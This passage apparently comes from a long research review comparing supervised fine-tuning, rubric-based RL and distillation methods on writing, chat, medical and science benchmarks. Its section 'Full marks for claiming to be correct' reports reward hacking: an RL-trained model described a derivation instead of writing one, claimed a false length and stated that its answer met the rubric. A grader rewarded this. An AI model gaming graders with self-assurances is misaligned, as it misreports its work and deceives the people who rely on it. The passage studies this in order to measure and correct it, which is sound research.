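|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 49.5 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 12.6 |
| IFBench | 16.4 | 21.4 | 37.1 | 51.4 | 30.0 |
| WritingBench | 44.9 | 72.3 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 7.1 |
| CreateWriting-V3 | 36.0 | 66.9 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 3.5 |
| Arena-Hard V2 | 5.2 | 34.9 | 65.6 | 74.4 | 39.5 |

Much of the improvement over the base model came from SFT. On CreateWriting-V3, SFT accounted for 30.9 of the 34.4 points gained across the two stages, or about 90%. It also accounted for most of the gain on WritingBench and IFEval. RL accounted for most of the gain on IFBench, where SFT added only 5 points, and for more than half of the gain on Arena-Hard V2.

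Whether SFT or RL contributed more on Arena-Hard V2 depends on the scale. RL added more points than SFT, 39.5 compared with 29.7, but the base model started at 5.2, near the bottom of the scale, where win rates move slowly. SFT multiplied the base model's odds of beating the baseline by about 9.8, and RL then multiplied the SFT model's odds by about 5.4. SFT contributed more by that measure, though part of its contribution was teaching a text predictor to answer. On either scale, the jump from 5.2 to 74.4 greatly overstates what RL added.

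With SFT alone, the model also scored higher than Alibaba's own post-trained version on some tests. Li and colleagues tested Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter instruct model in its mode without written-out reasoning, and it scored 21.0 on Arena-Hard V2 and 63.6 on WritingBench. The SFT model scored 34.9 and 72.3. The instruct model did better than the SFT model on instruction following, scoring 85.6 on IFEval and 28.2 on IFBench.

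### Where SFT beat RL

Li and colleagues report that the base model scores lowest in every domain, then SFT, then RL alone, then SFT followed by RL, which scores highest. But their table shows that the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher on CreateWriting-V3 after SFT (66.9) than after RL alone (62.9). The ranking doesn't hold for the writing domain as a whole either, because RL alone leads by 4 points on WritingBench and both methods average 69.6 across the two tests.

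Calculating the gains in the other order gives a similar result. On creative writing, the model trained with both SFT and RL scored 7.5 points higher than the model trained with RL alone and 3.5 points higher than the one trained with SFT alone. On Arena-Hard V2, the differences were 8.8 and 39.5 points. The GPT-5.1 examples therefore improved creative writing more than the rubric reward did, whichever order is used for the calculation.

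The smaller model follows the claimed order, but only just in creative writing.

| Benchmark, 4B model | Base | SFT | RL alone | SFT then RL | Gain from RL after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 34.9 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 18.8 |
| IFBench | 13.5 | 20.4 | 29.3 | 45.9 | 25.5 |
| WritingBench | 34.8 | 67.6 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 6.5 |
| CreateWriting-V3 | 25.4 | 39.6 | 40.0 | 43.9 | 4.3 |
| Arena-Hard V2 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 29.9 | 54.5 | 43.3 |

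Here RL alone leads SFT by 0.4 points on creative writing, which is too little to count as a difference, so the reversal at 14 billion parameters may be partly due to chance. At both sizes, though, RL after SFT added a lot on chat and IFBench, a moderate amount on IFEval and little on the two writing tests.

The result on stories may be weak because RL can only reinforce what the model already writes. A base model seldom produces a well-made story, so its eight attempts at a prompt may include none worth reinforcing, whereas SFT trains it on finished stories by GPT-5.1. The rubrics may also be better at rewarding required content than good prose. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

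### What differed between the SFT and RL stages

The experiment didn't include a run that gave the SFT model more SFT instead of RL, so it can't show how much of the later gain required RL.

RL involved far more training than SFT. SFT used about 30,000 answers, while RL used about 110,000 prompts and sampled eight new answers each time it used a prompt. Grading eight answers to each of the roughly 17,500 writing prompts on some 30 criteria would alone take around 4.2 million judgments per pass through the data. If the SFT sample had the same mix of domains as the whole dataset, it contained about 2,700 chat answers, while the chat RL run used nearly 10,000 prompts. An obvious control would have been SFT on GPT-5.1's best answers to all 110,000 prompts.

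Both stages also relied on stronger models. GPT-5.1 supplied the SFT answers and helped write the rubrics, and gpt-oss-120B graded every RL answer. The RL model therefore received feedback from gpt-oss-120B throughout training, while SFT used that grader at most once, to choose the answers.

The RL scores also come from separate models. Li and colleagues trained one SFT model on all domains together but ran RL separately for each domain. The instruction-following model scored 92.6 on IFEval, the writing model scored 79.4 on WritingBench, and the chat model scored 74.4 on Arena-Hard V2. The study therefore doesn't establish that one model can reach all these scores.

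A model trained on only one skill can do badly at others. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model only on constraints that code can check. It scored 87.8 on IFEval but 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark. They attribute its low scores outside instruction following to the lack of any earlier post-training, so this is an extreme case. A specialist that starts from an SFT model would probably lose less, but Li and colleagues don't report how their specialists perform outside the domains they were trained on.

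**Overlap between the training data and the instruction-following tests** affects IFEval more than IFBench. RubricHub takes its instruction prompts from IFTRAIN, the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench. They wrote 29 new constraint types for training, all separate from the 58 in IFBench. But their training prompts also use constraint types from IFEval, and some of these appear in RubricHub. For example, one of RubricHub's sample prompts bans commas, which is an IFEval constraint. In the experiments by Pyatkin and colleagues, training on IFEval's constraint types raised IFEval scores.

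The rise on IFEval therefore partly reflects practice on the same kinds of constraint. The rise on IFBench is better evidence of a general skill because its constraints were new, although its prompts, like the training prompts, are ordinary requests with checkable conditions attached. Programs also determine much of the reward in this domain. In the comma example, programs check three of the four equally weighted criteria, and the grader model judges only whether the answer addresses the question.

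The SFT stage may have included very little practice of this kind. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the SFT data released with RubricHub as 26,194 answers covering writing, chat, health and science, with no mention of instruction following. If Li and colleagues trained on the same data, or on that plus a few thousand other answers, it is unsurprising that SFT gained only 5 points on IFBench. The filter was also lenient. Its threshold was 0.6, so an answer judged on four equal criteria could break one constraint, score 0.75 and still enter the SFT data. RL's 30-point gain on IFBench may therefore be partly due to a weak SFT stage.

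### Missing details about the chat score

Li and colleagues give one score for each model on each benchmark, with no margin of error and no results from repeated training runs. They don't name the Arena-Hard judge, say whether they used style control, or report answer lengths. They mention an internal dialogue survey as another chat test, but their main chat results include only Arena-Hard V2.

The lack of reported answer lengths matters because the reward gives the model little reason to be brief. Answers can be at most 8,192 tokens long, and a penalty discourages answers that approach this limit. With the settings Li and colleagues list, the standard form of the penalty begins at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Below that, an answer can grow without penalty, and each addition may satisfy another rubric criterion. Some rubrics reward concision, but in the card example that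 criterion is worth 4 of the 124 points.

There is indirect evidence that the chat scores included style control. Hou and colleagues used the official style-controlled protocol and measured 21.09 for the 14-billion-parameter instruct model, close to the 21.0 that Li and colleagues reported. The two studies' scores for that model on the two writing tests also match within half a point. But they disagree about the 4-billion-parameter instruct model, which scored 20.6 in the earlier study and 7.91 in the later one. Unless that is an isolated error, the protocols differed in some way.

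### Level with GPT-5 on chat, far behind on science

The 14-billion-parameter chat specialist scored 74.4 on Arena-Hard V2. Li and colleagues list scores of 72.5 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 49.1 for GPT-4.1 and 80.8 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, GPT-5 scored 85.7 and the best 14-billion-parameter version, the science specialist, scored 58.5. The chat specialist may well score lower than 58.5.

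The 1.9-point difference on Arena-Hard V2 could be chance, because with 750 prompts, sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.6 points. "Level with GPT-5" is a fairer description than "above GPT-5", though still a surprising result for a model of this size.

It's possible that the small model is that good at this kind of task. A model with 14 billion parameters can store far less specialised knowledge than GPT-5, but chat and expert science require different things. The small model could still learn to notice what a request implies, cover every part of it and explain the answer clearly. RL trained it to do this on real chat prompts, with rubrics that frontier models helped to write, whereas GPT-5 has to serve many other purposes. Since the two models were never compared directly, they could also win equally often against the baseline even if one would usually beat the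 other.

The other possibility is that the chat specialist has learned to write the kind of answer that judge models score highly. The training rubrics reward displayed equations, bold headings and extra explanation. A judge model may favor the same features, in which case the score could rise without a matching rise in correctness or usefulness. GPT-5's stronger reasoning should help it on the software and mathematics questions in Arena-Hard V2. It also led on both writing tests, by 83.9 to 79.4 on WritingBench and by 84.0 to 70.4 on CreateWriting-V3, although Li and colleagues took those GPT-5 scores from other reports.

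Both could be partly true. It would be easier to decide between them if we had human comparisons of the two models' answers, or knew how many of their software and mathematics answers are correct, but Li and colleagues report neither.

### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Li and colleagues varied the grader, the rubrics and the SFT data separately, but measured the effects almost entirely on medical tests. The results may not carry over to writing or chat, where criteria are harder to judge.

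For the grader experiment, they ran RL from the 14-billion-parameter base model with four different training graders.

| Training grader | Parameters | Score on HealthBench | Score on LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 66.4 | 77.7 |

A better grader raised the model's HealthBench score by about 6 points, but even with the weakest grader, the model scored far above its base score of 22.8 and above the 44.4 it reached with SFT. The 30-billion-parameter grader agreed with people almost as well as the larger graders did, yet it produced a clearly weaker model. Agreement on a fixed sample of answers may be a poor guide to how a grader performs once a model is training against it.

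Changing the rubrics had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from an earlier dataset by Gunjal and colleagues but replaced its rubrics with their own, the HealthBench score after RL rose from 47.7 to 62.1. A similar replacement on science questions raised the score on ResearchQA, a test of long scholarly answers, from 76.7 to 82.5. Within their own method, the HealthBench score was 60.9 with rubrics that a single model wrote without the reference answers or principles, and 66.2 with rubrics from the full three-step process. The step that makes rubrics harder contributed 1.2 points of that 5.3-point difference.

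Adding criteria with negative weights, which subtract points for faults, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the grader, which is less accurate on negative criteria, so they trained the main models on positive criteria only. This training does not penalize padding or an awkward style unless a positive criterion covers it.

The experiment most relevant to SFT varied the number of candidate answers for each prompt. With one candidate, the SFT answers had an average rubric score of 63.45 out of 100, and the model trained on them scored 43.61 on HealthBench. When Li and colleagues chose the best of 12, the answers averaged 79.51 and the model scored 48.81, a gain of 5.2 points. The main experiment used only six candidates, so its SFT stage was probably weaker than it could have been. But even 48.81 is far below the 66.2 from RL alone, so better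 selection closes only a small part of the gap on medical prompts.

### Later experiments with the same data

Hou and colleagues used RubricHub in August 2026 to test a new training method, with ordinary rubric RL and SFT as baselines. They used the same grader, gpt-oss-120B, and again trained a separate RL model for each domain. Their study isn't an independent replication, because several of them work at Li Auto and one also worked on RubricHub. This time, both baselines start from Alibaba's instruct models, so the scores no longer include the effect of teaching a base model to answer.

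| Model and benchmark | Instruct model | After SFT | After rubric RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, WritingBench | 56.14 | 66.43 | 70.92 |
| 4B, creative writing | 40.28 | 32.96 | 43.30 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard V2 | 7.91 | 11.39 | 20.76 |
| 14B, WritingBench | 63.24 | 73.31 | 76.89 |
| 14B, creative writing | 64.94 | 60.60 | 64.93 |
| 14B, Arena-Hard V2 | 21.09 | 33.74 | 49.94 |

RL beat SFT on all of these tests, including creative writing, where SFT made both models worse. But RL left the larger model's creative writing score almost unchanged, at 64.93 compared with 64.94 before. Hou and colleagues evaluated each model three times, and the creative writing scores typically varied by less than a point, so the lack of a gain is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the evaluation.

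The two studies' results are closer than the reversal suggests. In both, the 14-billion-parameter model scored between 60.6 and 66.9 on creative writing after either method alone, close to the roughly 65 that Alibaba's post-training had already achieved. SFT looks very effective when it starts from a base model at 36.0, but harmful when it starts from an instruct model at 64.94. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, only SFT followed by RL scored clearly above roughly 65, reaching 70.4.

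On Arena-Hard V2, RL scored 16.2 points higher than SFT at 14 billion parameters, about half the 30.7-point gap in the earlier study. The RL model trained from an instruct model scored 49.9, well below the 65.6 of the one that Li and colleagues trained from the base model. The longer training in the earlier study might explain this, as might a difference in how the two teams ran the benchmark.

Hou and colleagues caution that their SFT run is a reference point, not a control with matched data. It used 26,194 answers pooled from four domains, while the four RL runs used 86,355 prompts in total. Their results therefore share the main weakness of the original comparison.

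Extending the 4-billion-parameter model's rubric RL run on writing from 280 to 400 steps raised its WritingBench score from 70.92 to 71.92. Its creative writing score, however, peaked at 44.57 after 340 steps and then fell to 42.53.

The paper's own method, RISE-RL, adds something close to supervised training to rubric RL. Early in the run, it selects up to five important criteria that the model keeps missing and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes new answers to the expanded prompt. RISE-RL keeps those that score above the average of the unaided answers and trains the model to produce them from the original prompt, while ordinary RL continues. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 70.96 on creative writing and 57.97 on Arena-Hard V2 with RISE-RL, compared with 64.93 and 49.94 with rubric RL alone. So the model was able to learn some of what rubric RL alone had failed to teach,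 and training on selected answers of its own helped it do so.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), by other researchers, trains separate models on RubricHub's medical, writing and dialogue prompts to study reward hacking.

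## Can supervised methods catch up when they use the same rubrics?

In Li and colleagues' experiments, RL used the rubrics far more than SFT did. Some of RL's lead may therefore come from the information in the rubrics, which a supervised method could also use. Several 2026 studies test this by showing the rubric to a teacher model, which trains a student without any reward. On medical and science prompts, this method roughly matched rubric RL with a small grader, but RL did better on science with a stronger grader. Only one of the studies also covers writing and chat, where ordinary SFT on a strong model's answers matched or beat RL.

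The general argument for RL is that a model trains on its own mistakes. SFT shows a model how to continue good answers, but in use the model has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can put it in a situation the examples didn't cover. The argument for SFT is that the model learns from a stronger model, including facts or techniques it would never have produced itself.

On-policy distillation is designed to provide both benefits. The student model writes an answer, and the teacher model supplies its probabilities for every possible next token at each position.

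### Teaching with the rubric in view

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, use the same model as teacher and student. Their method, RGSD, relies on the fact that a model answers much better when it can read the rubric. On RubricHub's medical prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33% from the prompt alone and 78% with the rubric in view. On science prompts, it scored 38% and 73%. RGSD tries to transfer some of that improvement to the model when it can't see the rubric:

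1. Training starts with two copies of one model. The teacher stays frozen, and only the student changes.
2. The student reads the prompt and writes one answer.
3. The teacher reads the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer. At each position, it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given what the student had written so far.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student answers the next prompts.

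For an answer of T tokens, the quantity to reduce is:

loss = (1/T) Σₜ D(student's probabilities at token t, teacher's probabilities at token t)

D is a capped form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Training uses no grader or reward.

In the lighthouse story, GRPO reinforced the line that revealed the sender along with the rest of answer A. A teacher shown "the ending leaves the sender unknown" should instead give the sender's name a low probability at that point, so the correction applies mostly to the name.

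For reasoning models, Rezaei and colleagues made one change, training the student only on the final answers. Given the rubric, Qwen3-4B-Thinking referred to it in about 70% of its written-out reasoning on medical prompts, often citing criteria by number. A student trained on this reasoning would learn to cite criteria it had not been given. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) proposes a similar method for reasoning models, also without a grader.

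### Level with GRPO, until the grader improves

Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO on medical and science prompts only. GRPO sampled 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. GPT-5.4 judged the final models on 300 prompts per test. Each cell gives the gain in points from GRPO, then from RGSD.

| Model | RubricHub medical | HealthBench | RubricHub science | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
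| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 / 8.0 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 11.3 / 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 / 11.9 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 9.7 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.3 / 7.5 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 4.0 / 7.9 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 3.2 |

GRPO and RGSD each lead in 8 of the 16 comparisons. GRPO leads in 7 of the 8 on Qwen2.5, and RGSD leads in 7 of the 8 on Qwen3. Their average gains are almost equal. In medicine, GRPO gains 5.9 points and RGSD 6.1, and in science, GRPO gains 4.5 and RGSD 4.9. Most of the results come from a single training run, and Rezaei and colleagues treat differences below one point as ties.

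This parity depends on GRPO's grader. With gpt-oss-120B as the grader instead of GPT-4o-mini, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RubricHub science from 32.4 to 39.2, about twice the gain from RGSD, which reached 35.9. In medicine the two were still level, at 36.7 and 36.8. Li and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120B as their grader, so RGSD might not have kept up with their RL runs.

RGSD requires much less grading than GRPO, which needed 80 grader calls per prompt over five passes through the data, or about 1.0 million calls for medicine and 1.6 million for science. But RGSD can't train the model to do better than it already does when shown the rubric, and it recovered only about 20% of the improvement from seeing the rubric in medicine and 11% in science.

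Methods with equal rubric scores can also differ in accuracy. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 list and check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's HealthBench answers. Before training, an answer contained about 16 claims, of which 30.5% were false. After GRPO, it contained 38, of which 45.1% were false, and after RGSD, it contained 26, of which 35.1% were false. GPT-5.4 checked the claims from memory, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it applied the same check to both methods.

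### Copying rubric-guided answers isn't enough

RGSD still trains on the student's own answers, as RL does. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (Bablani, Gupta and Chen, 2026) compares a similar self-distillation method with SFT. For SFT, each model answered medical prompts with the rubric in view, then was trained to reproduce those answers without it. Both methods therefore used the same rubrics and the same model. The table gives HealthBench scores out of 100, with the best of four variants shown for self-distillation.

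| Model | Before training | SFT on rubric-guided answers | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9 | 22.6 | 26.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 21.3 |

SFT helped only the Llama model, and another test suggests why. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's answers instead of on its own answers, its score fell to 15.4, below where it started. This supports the argument that a model should train on its own mistakes. But self-distillation also trains a model on its own mistakes, without a reward, so this benefit isn't unique to RL.

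Self-distillation's lead over GRPO is less convincing, because the GRPO runs produced little improvement. GRPO training on RubricHub's science prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's ResearchQA score by only 0.2 points. Rezaei and colleagues raised the same model's score on that benchmark by 9.7 points with GRPO, using about 20,000 prompts instead of 1,000. The gains from self-distillation were similar in the two studies, at 9.2 and 8.6 points.

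Bablani and colleagues also ran IFEval on the models they had trained on medical prompts. GRPO changed the scores by −1.5 to +1.3 points, and self-distillation with rubrics changed them by −4.6 to +2.1. With medical rubrics, neither method reliably improved general instruction following.

### Distillation as a starting point for RL

Developers can also use distillation instead of SFT before RL. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on health and science prompts, using on-policy distillation (OPD) from a larger teacher model with access to the rubric. Qwen2.5-32B was the teacher for the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models, and Llama-3.1-70B was the teacher for the 8B Llama model.

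In the SFT version, the same teacher was given the rubric and wrote four answers to each prompt, and the student trained on them. In OPD, the student wrote the answers and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens at each position. The two methods therefore differ in both who writes the answers and how much information the student gets from each token. GRPO training followed, with Qwen3-32B as the grader.

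The training sets had 4,500 prompts for HealthBench, 16,961 for ResearchQA and 28,918 for RubricHub science, with 500 test prompts for each. GPT-4o-mini judged the final models and had to quote supporting text before crediting a content criterion.

| Model and test | RL alone | SFT | OPD | SFT then RL | OPD then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, HealthBench | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
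| 3B, ResearchQA | 66.7 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 77.6 |
| 3B, RubricHub science | 62.0 | 60.6 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| 7B, HealthBench | 58.3 | 51.3 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 67.3 |
| 7B, ResearchQA | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.4 | 72.1 | 79.7 |
| 7B, RubricHub science | 65.1 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 8B, HealthBench | 60.2 | 47.1 | 50.1 | 52.6 | 63.4 |

On-policy distillation (OPD) followed by RL scored highest on every test, beating SFT followed by RL by 1.4 to 10.8 points. It also beat OPD alone by 9.1 to 18.3 points. More distillation probably wouldn't have closed that gap, because the students' scores levelled off well below the teacher's.

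Whether OPD alone can match RL alone depends partly on the judge. RL scored higher on all three benchmarks when the judge was Qwen3-32B, which was also the training grader. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, OPD scored higher on RubricHub science at both model sizes, so some of RL's apparent lead on that benchmark may come from a better fit to the grader used in training.

Too much SFT can limit what RL adds later. On held-out HealthBench prompts, longer SFT led to lower scores after RL for Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama model, while longer OPD did not. SFT also made the models' choice of words more predictable, which leaves RL fewer different answers to compare. This can't be the whole explanation, because sampling more varied teacher answers made the SFT model less predictable but did not raise its reward after 200 RL steps.

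The results support both general arguments: that the teacher's knowledge matters, and that training on the student's own answers helps. Replacing a 3B teacher with a 14B one raised the 3B student's best scores on HealthBench and RubricHub science, and the same teacher prepared students for RL better through OPD than through SFT. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the teacher's knowledge with training on the student's answers in a different way. It compares the teacher's answers with the student's to write a rubric of what the student's answers are missing, then uses that rubric as an RL reward.

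### Full marks for claiming to be correct

On RubricHub's science prompts, SFT followed by RL also led to severe reward hacking. One prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model described a derivation instead of giving one, wrote that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." Qwen3-32B gave this answer full marks. It gave 0.648 to an answer with actual formulas from the model trained with OPD and then RL.

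To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues examined 4,096 training answers from step 600 of the RL stage, eight for each prompt. A keyword search flagged 3,082 (75.2%) that mentioned the rubric or included assurances about their own correctness, length or structure. Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for such assurances alone and to quote supporting text. A final check removed credit where the quotation was missing or had no real content.

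| Stage of grading | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8297 |
| After regrading the flagged answers | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

All three means in the table cover all 4,096 answers, including the 1,014 unflagged ones, which kept their original scores. The flagged answers' scores therefore fell more than the means did, by an average of 0.54 on regrading and 0.57 after the check on quotations.

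Under the original grading, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups. In those groups, the rubric reward couldn't favour an answer that contained a real derivation over one that only claimed to.

For OPD followed by RL, regrading lowered the mean score only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the keyword search flagged 1.7% of those answers and the rest kept their scores, so the small drop is weak evidence that the answers were sound. The table of final results is a better check, because GPT-4o-mini had to find evidence in every answer. The SFT-then-RL models still scored 68.2 and 81.5 on science in that table, so the regraded mean of 0.4040 doesn't represent every model trained that way.

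Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's habit of claiming success began in the SFT data. They had told the teacher to maximise its rubric score, and its answers may have included such claims, which RL then rewarded. In another run they dropped that instruction, but after RL the model wrote outlines telling the reader what to discuss. Regrading lowered that run's mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. A better grader might have prevented both problems.

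### Writing and chat

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares SFT, self-distillation and rubric RL on writing, chat, medicine and science. It starts from Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off. SFT trains on RubricHub's released answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the judge, and the table gives averages over three training runs.

| Model and test | Before training | SFT | Self-distillation | Rubric RL |
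|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, WritingBench | 49.2 | 63.9 | 49.7 | 64.6 |
| 4B, creative writing | 27.9 | 35.5 | 27.7 | 35.0 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard V2 | 12.9 | 21.6 | 9.2 | 17.3 |
| 8B, WritingBench | 53.9 | 68.2 | 48.1 | 68.1 |
| 8B, creative writing | 36.0 | 43.8 | 23.2 | 38.9 |
| 8B, Arena-Hard V2 | 19.1 | 30.6 | 9.7 | 24.8 |

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, SFT beat rubric RL on chat at both model sizes and on creative writing at 8 billion parameters. The other three comparisons were within a point. Hou and colleagues used the same SFT data, but RL won all their writing and chat comparisons. Differences in the RL runs may explain much of this disagreement. In the first study, each RL run had 300 steps of 64 prompts, or 19,200 in all, while SFT made three passes through about 26,000 answers. Its RL grader was Doubao-mini, which Hou and colleagues did not use. The two studies also used different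 judges.

The chat result fits the argument that SFT brings in a stronger model's knowledge, since GPT-5.1 wrote the SFT answers. But SFT lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, from 42.9 to 31.0. Rubric RL on science prompts raised it to 49.8.

Self-distillation did badly, but this may not be a fair test of RGSD. During training, the model could generate only 2,048 tokens per answer with self-distillation, compared with 8,192 with RL, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes self-distillation's results to this lower limit. Self-distillation also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by a point, whereas RGSD had raised the scores of three of the four models that Rezaei and colleagues tested on that benchmark. The poor results may therefore be due more to this set-up than to applying the method to writing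 and chat.

### The missing match on compute

None of these studies compares rubric RL with repeated rejection sampling at equal compute, and there seems to be no 2026 study that does. Such a study could build on the GRPO runs by Rezaei and colleagues, which graded 80 answers per prompt in five rounds of 16. A matched RuFT run could sample 16 answers per prompt in each round, train on the best, and use the updated model for the next round. The SFT runs described here instead train on a fixed set of answers.

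Wang and colleagues tested how much answer selection matters. Their teacher wrote eight rubric-guided answers to each of 4,500 medical prompts, and separate SFT runs used the best four and the worst four. After 300 steps of RL, the resulting models scored about the same. This suggests that careful selection adds little when one strong teacher writes every candidate and RL follows. The test provides little evidence on whether rejection sampling can replace RL, because every model went on to RL.

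## Does rubric RL make models follow instructions better?

Training on rubrics raises scores on most instruction-following tests graded by a judge model. On IFEval and IFBench, which are graded by programs, models that have already had post-training gain little unless programs also supplied part of the training reward. It is mostly unclear how much of either gain SFT would have produced. Outside the RubricHub studies, only the earliest of the four relevant experiments included a comparison with SFT, and its rubric training used DPO instead of on-policy RL.

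### Checklists built from failed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). The researchers took 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had four small Qwen2.5 models write answers of varying quality. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read the answers to each request and wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail. For a request to make a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist covers whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

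In early trials, models trained on checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the answer must address the request directly, without padding, and suit its context.

The model wrote two answers to each request. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored both answers from 0 to 100 on every checklist item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a short program could check an item, they averaged in its result too. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the model on them with DPO. Despite RLCF's name, the model therefore generates no new answers during training. The method tests whether the information in checklists helps, but provides little evidence about on-policy RL.

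In the SFT arm, the same model learned to reproduce the larger model's answers to WildChat requests. In the RLCF arm, the larger model graded answers instead. Only RLCF benefited from the checklists, because the researchers didn't use them to select the SFT answers.

Other arms also used DPO but ranked the answers differently. One used Skywork, a reward model trained on preference data to give each answer a single score. Another used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge without a checklist.

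### A gain that depends on how IFEval is scored

These results start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Skywork reward model | Judge without checklist | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts, loose | 75.0 | 66.9 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 72.5 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 73.5 | 82.0 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
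| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 44.4 | 48.4 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 33.4 | 37.1 |

RLCF beat SFT on every row, and the checklists clearly contributed. RLCF scored 8.0 points higher on InFoBench and 5.0 points higher on FollowBench than training with the same judge model without a checklist, which also averaged 25 scores. The programs account for some of this gap, since RLCF scored 75.3 on FollowBench with them and 73.8 without them.

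Checklists that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote from the request alone worked less well. The model trained with them scored 74.3 on IFEval under loose scoring, slightly below its score before this training, and 72.8 on FollowBench. Such checklists tend to repeat the request, whereas a list of likely failures can add information the model didn't already have.

Training with Skywork, the ordinary reward model, produced better chat scores than RLCF, by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval, but it lowered the FollowBench and strict IFEval scores. A reward model can evidently be good at predicting which answer people prefer but bad at detecting whether an answer obeys a word limit.

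IFEval is the only test in the table that doesn't use a judge model, and its evidence for RLCF is weak. The 2.3-point gain under loose scoring is about 12 of the 541 prompts, and the gain under strict scoring is one prompt. If the scores before and after training came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat smaller because both scores use the same prompts, but the researchers note that slight differences on IFEval are probably noise.

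The gap between loose and strict scores also grew after RLCF, from 2.5 to 4.7 points. More answers seem to have followed an instruction but failed the strict check because of stray formatting or an extra line.

On FollowBench, the largest improvement was in content constraints, which narrow what an answer may discuss, where the score rose from 60.0 to 66.4. The researchers suggest that checklists train a model to attend to the whole request. But all the scores in this category are multiples of 0.8, which implies that there were 125 prompts and that the gain was only eight answers. The content score also fell below 60.0 when RLCF used only the judge's scores or only the programs, so the full method's gain may be partly due to chance.

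### Why SFT hurt one model and helped the other

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the base version of the instruct model. This time SFT improved every instruction-following score, and it beat RLCF on FollowBench.

| Test | Base model | SFT | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts, loose | 35.7 | 38.1 | 43.4 |
| IFEval, whole prompts, strict | 30.5 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
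| InFoBench | 74.8 | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 38.8 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 24.1 | 8.8 | 21.6 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 9.4 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

RLCF scored 5.3 points higher than SFT on IFEval with loose scoring and 2.4 points higher with strict scoring. Both scored far below the 75.0 that Alibaba's post-training achieved, so neither result shows the best its method could do with this base model.

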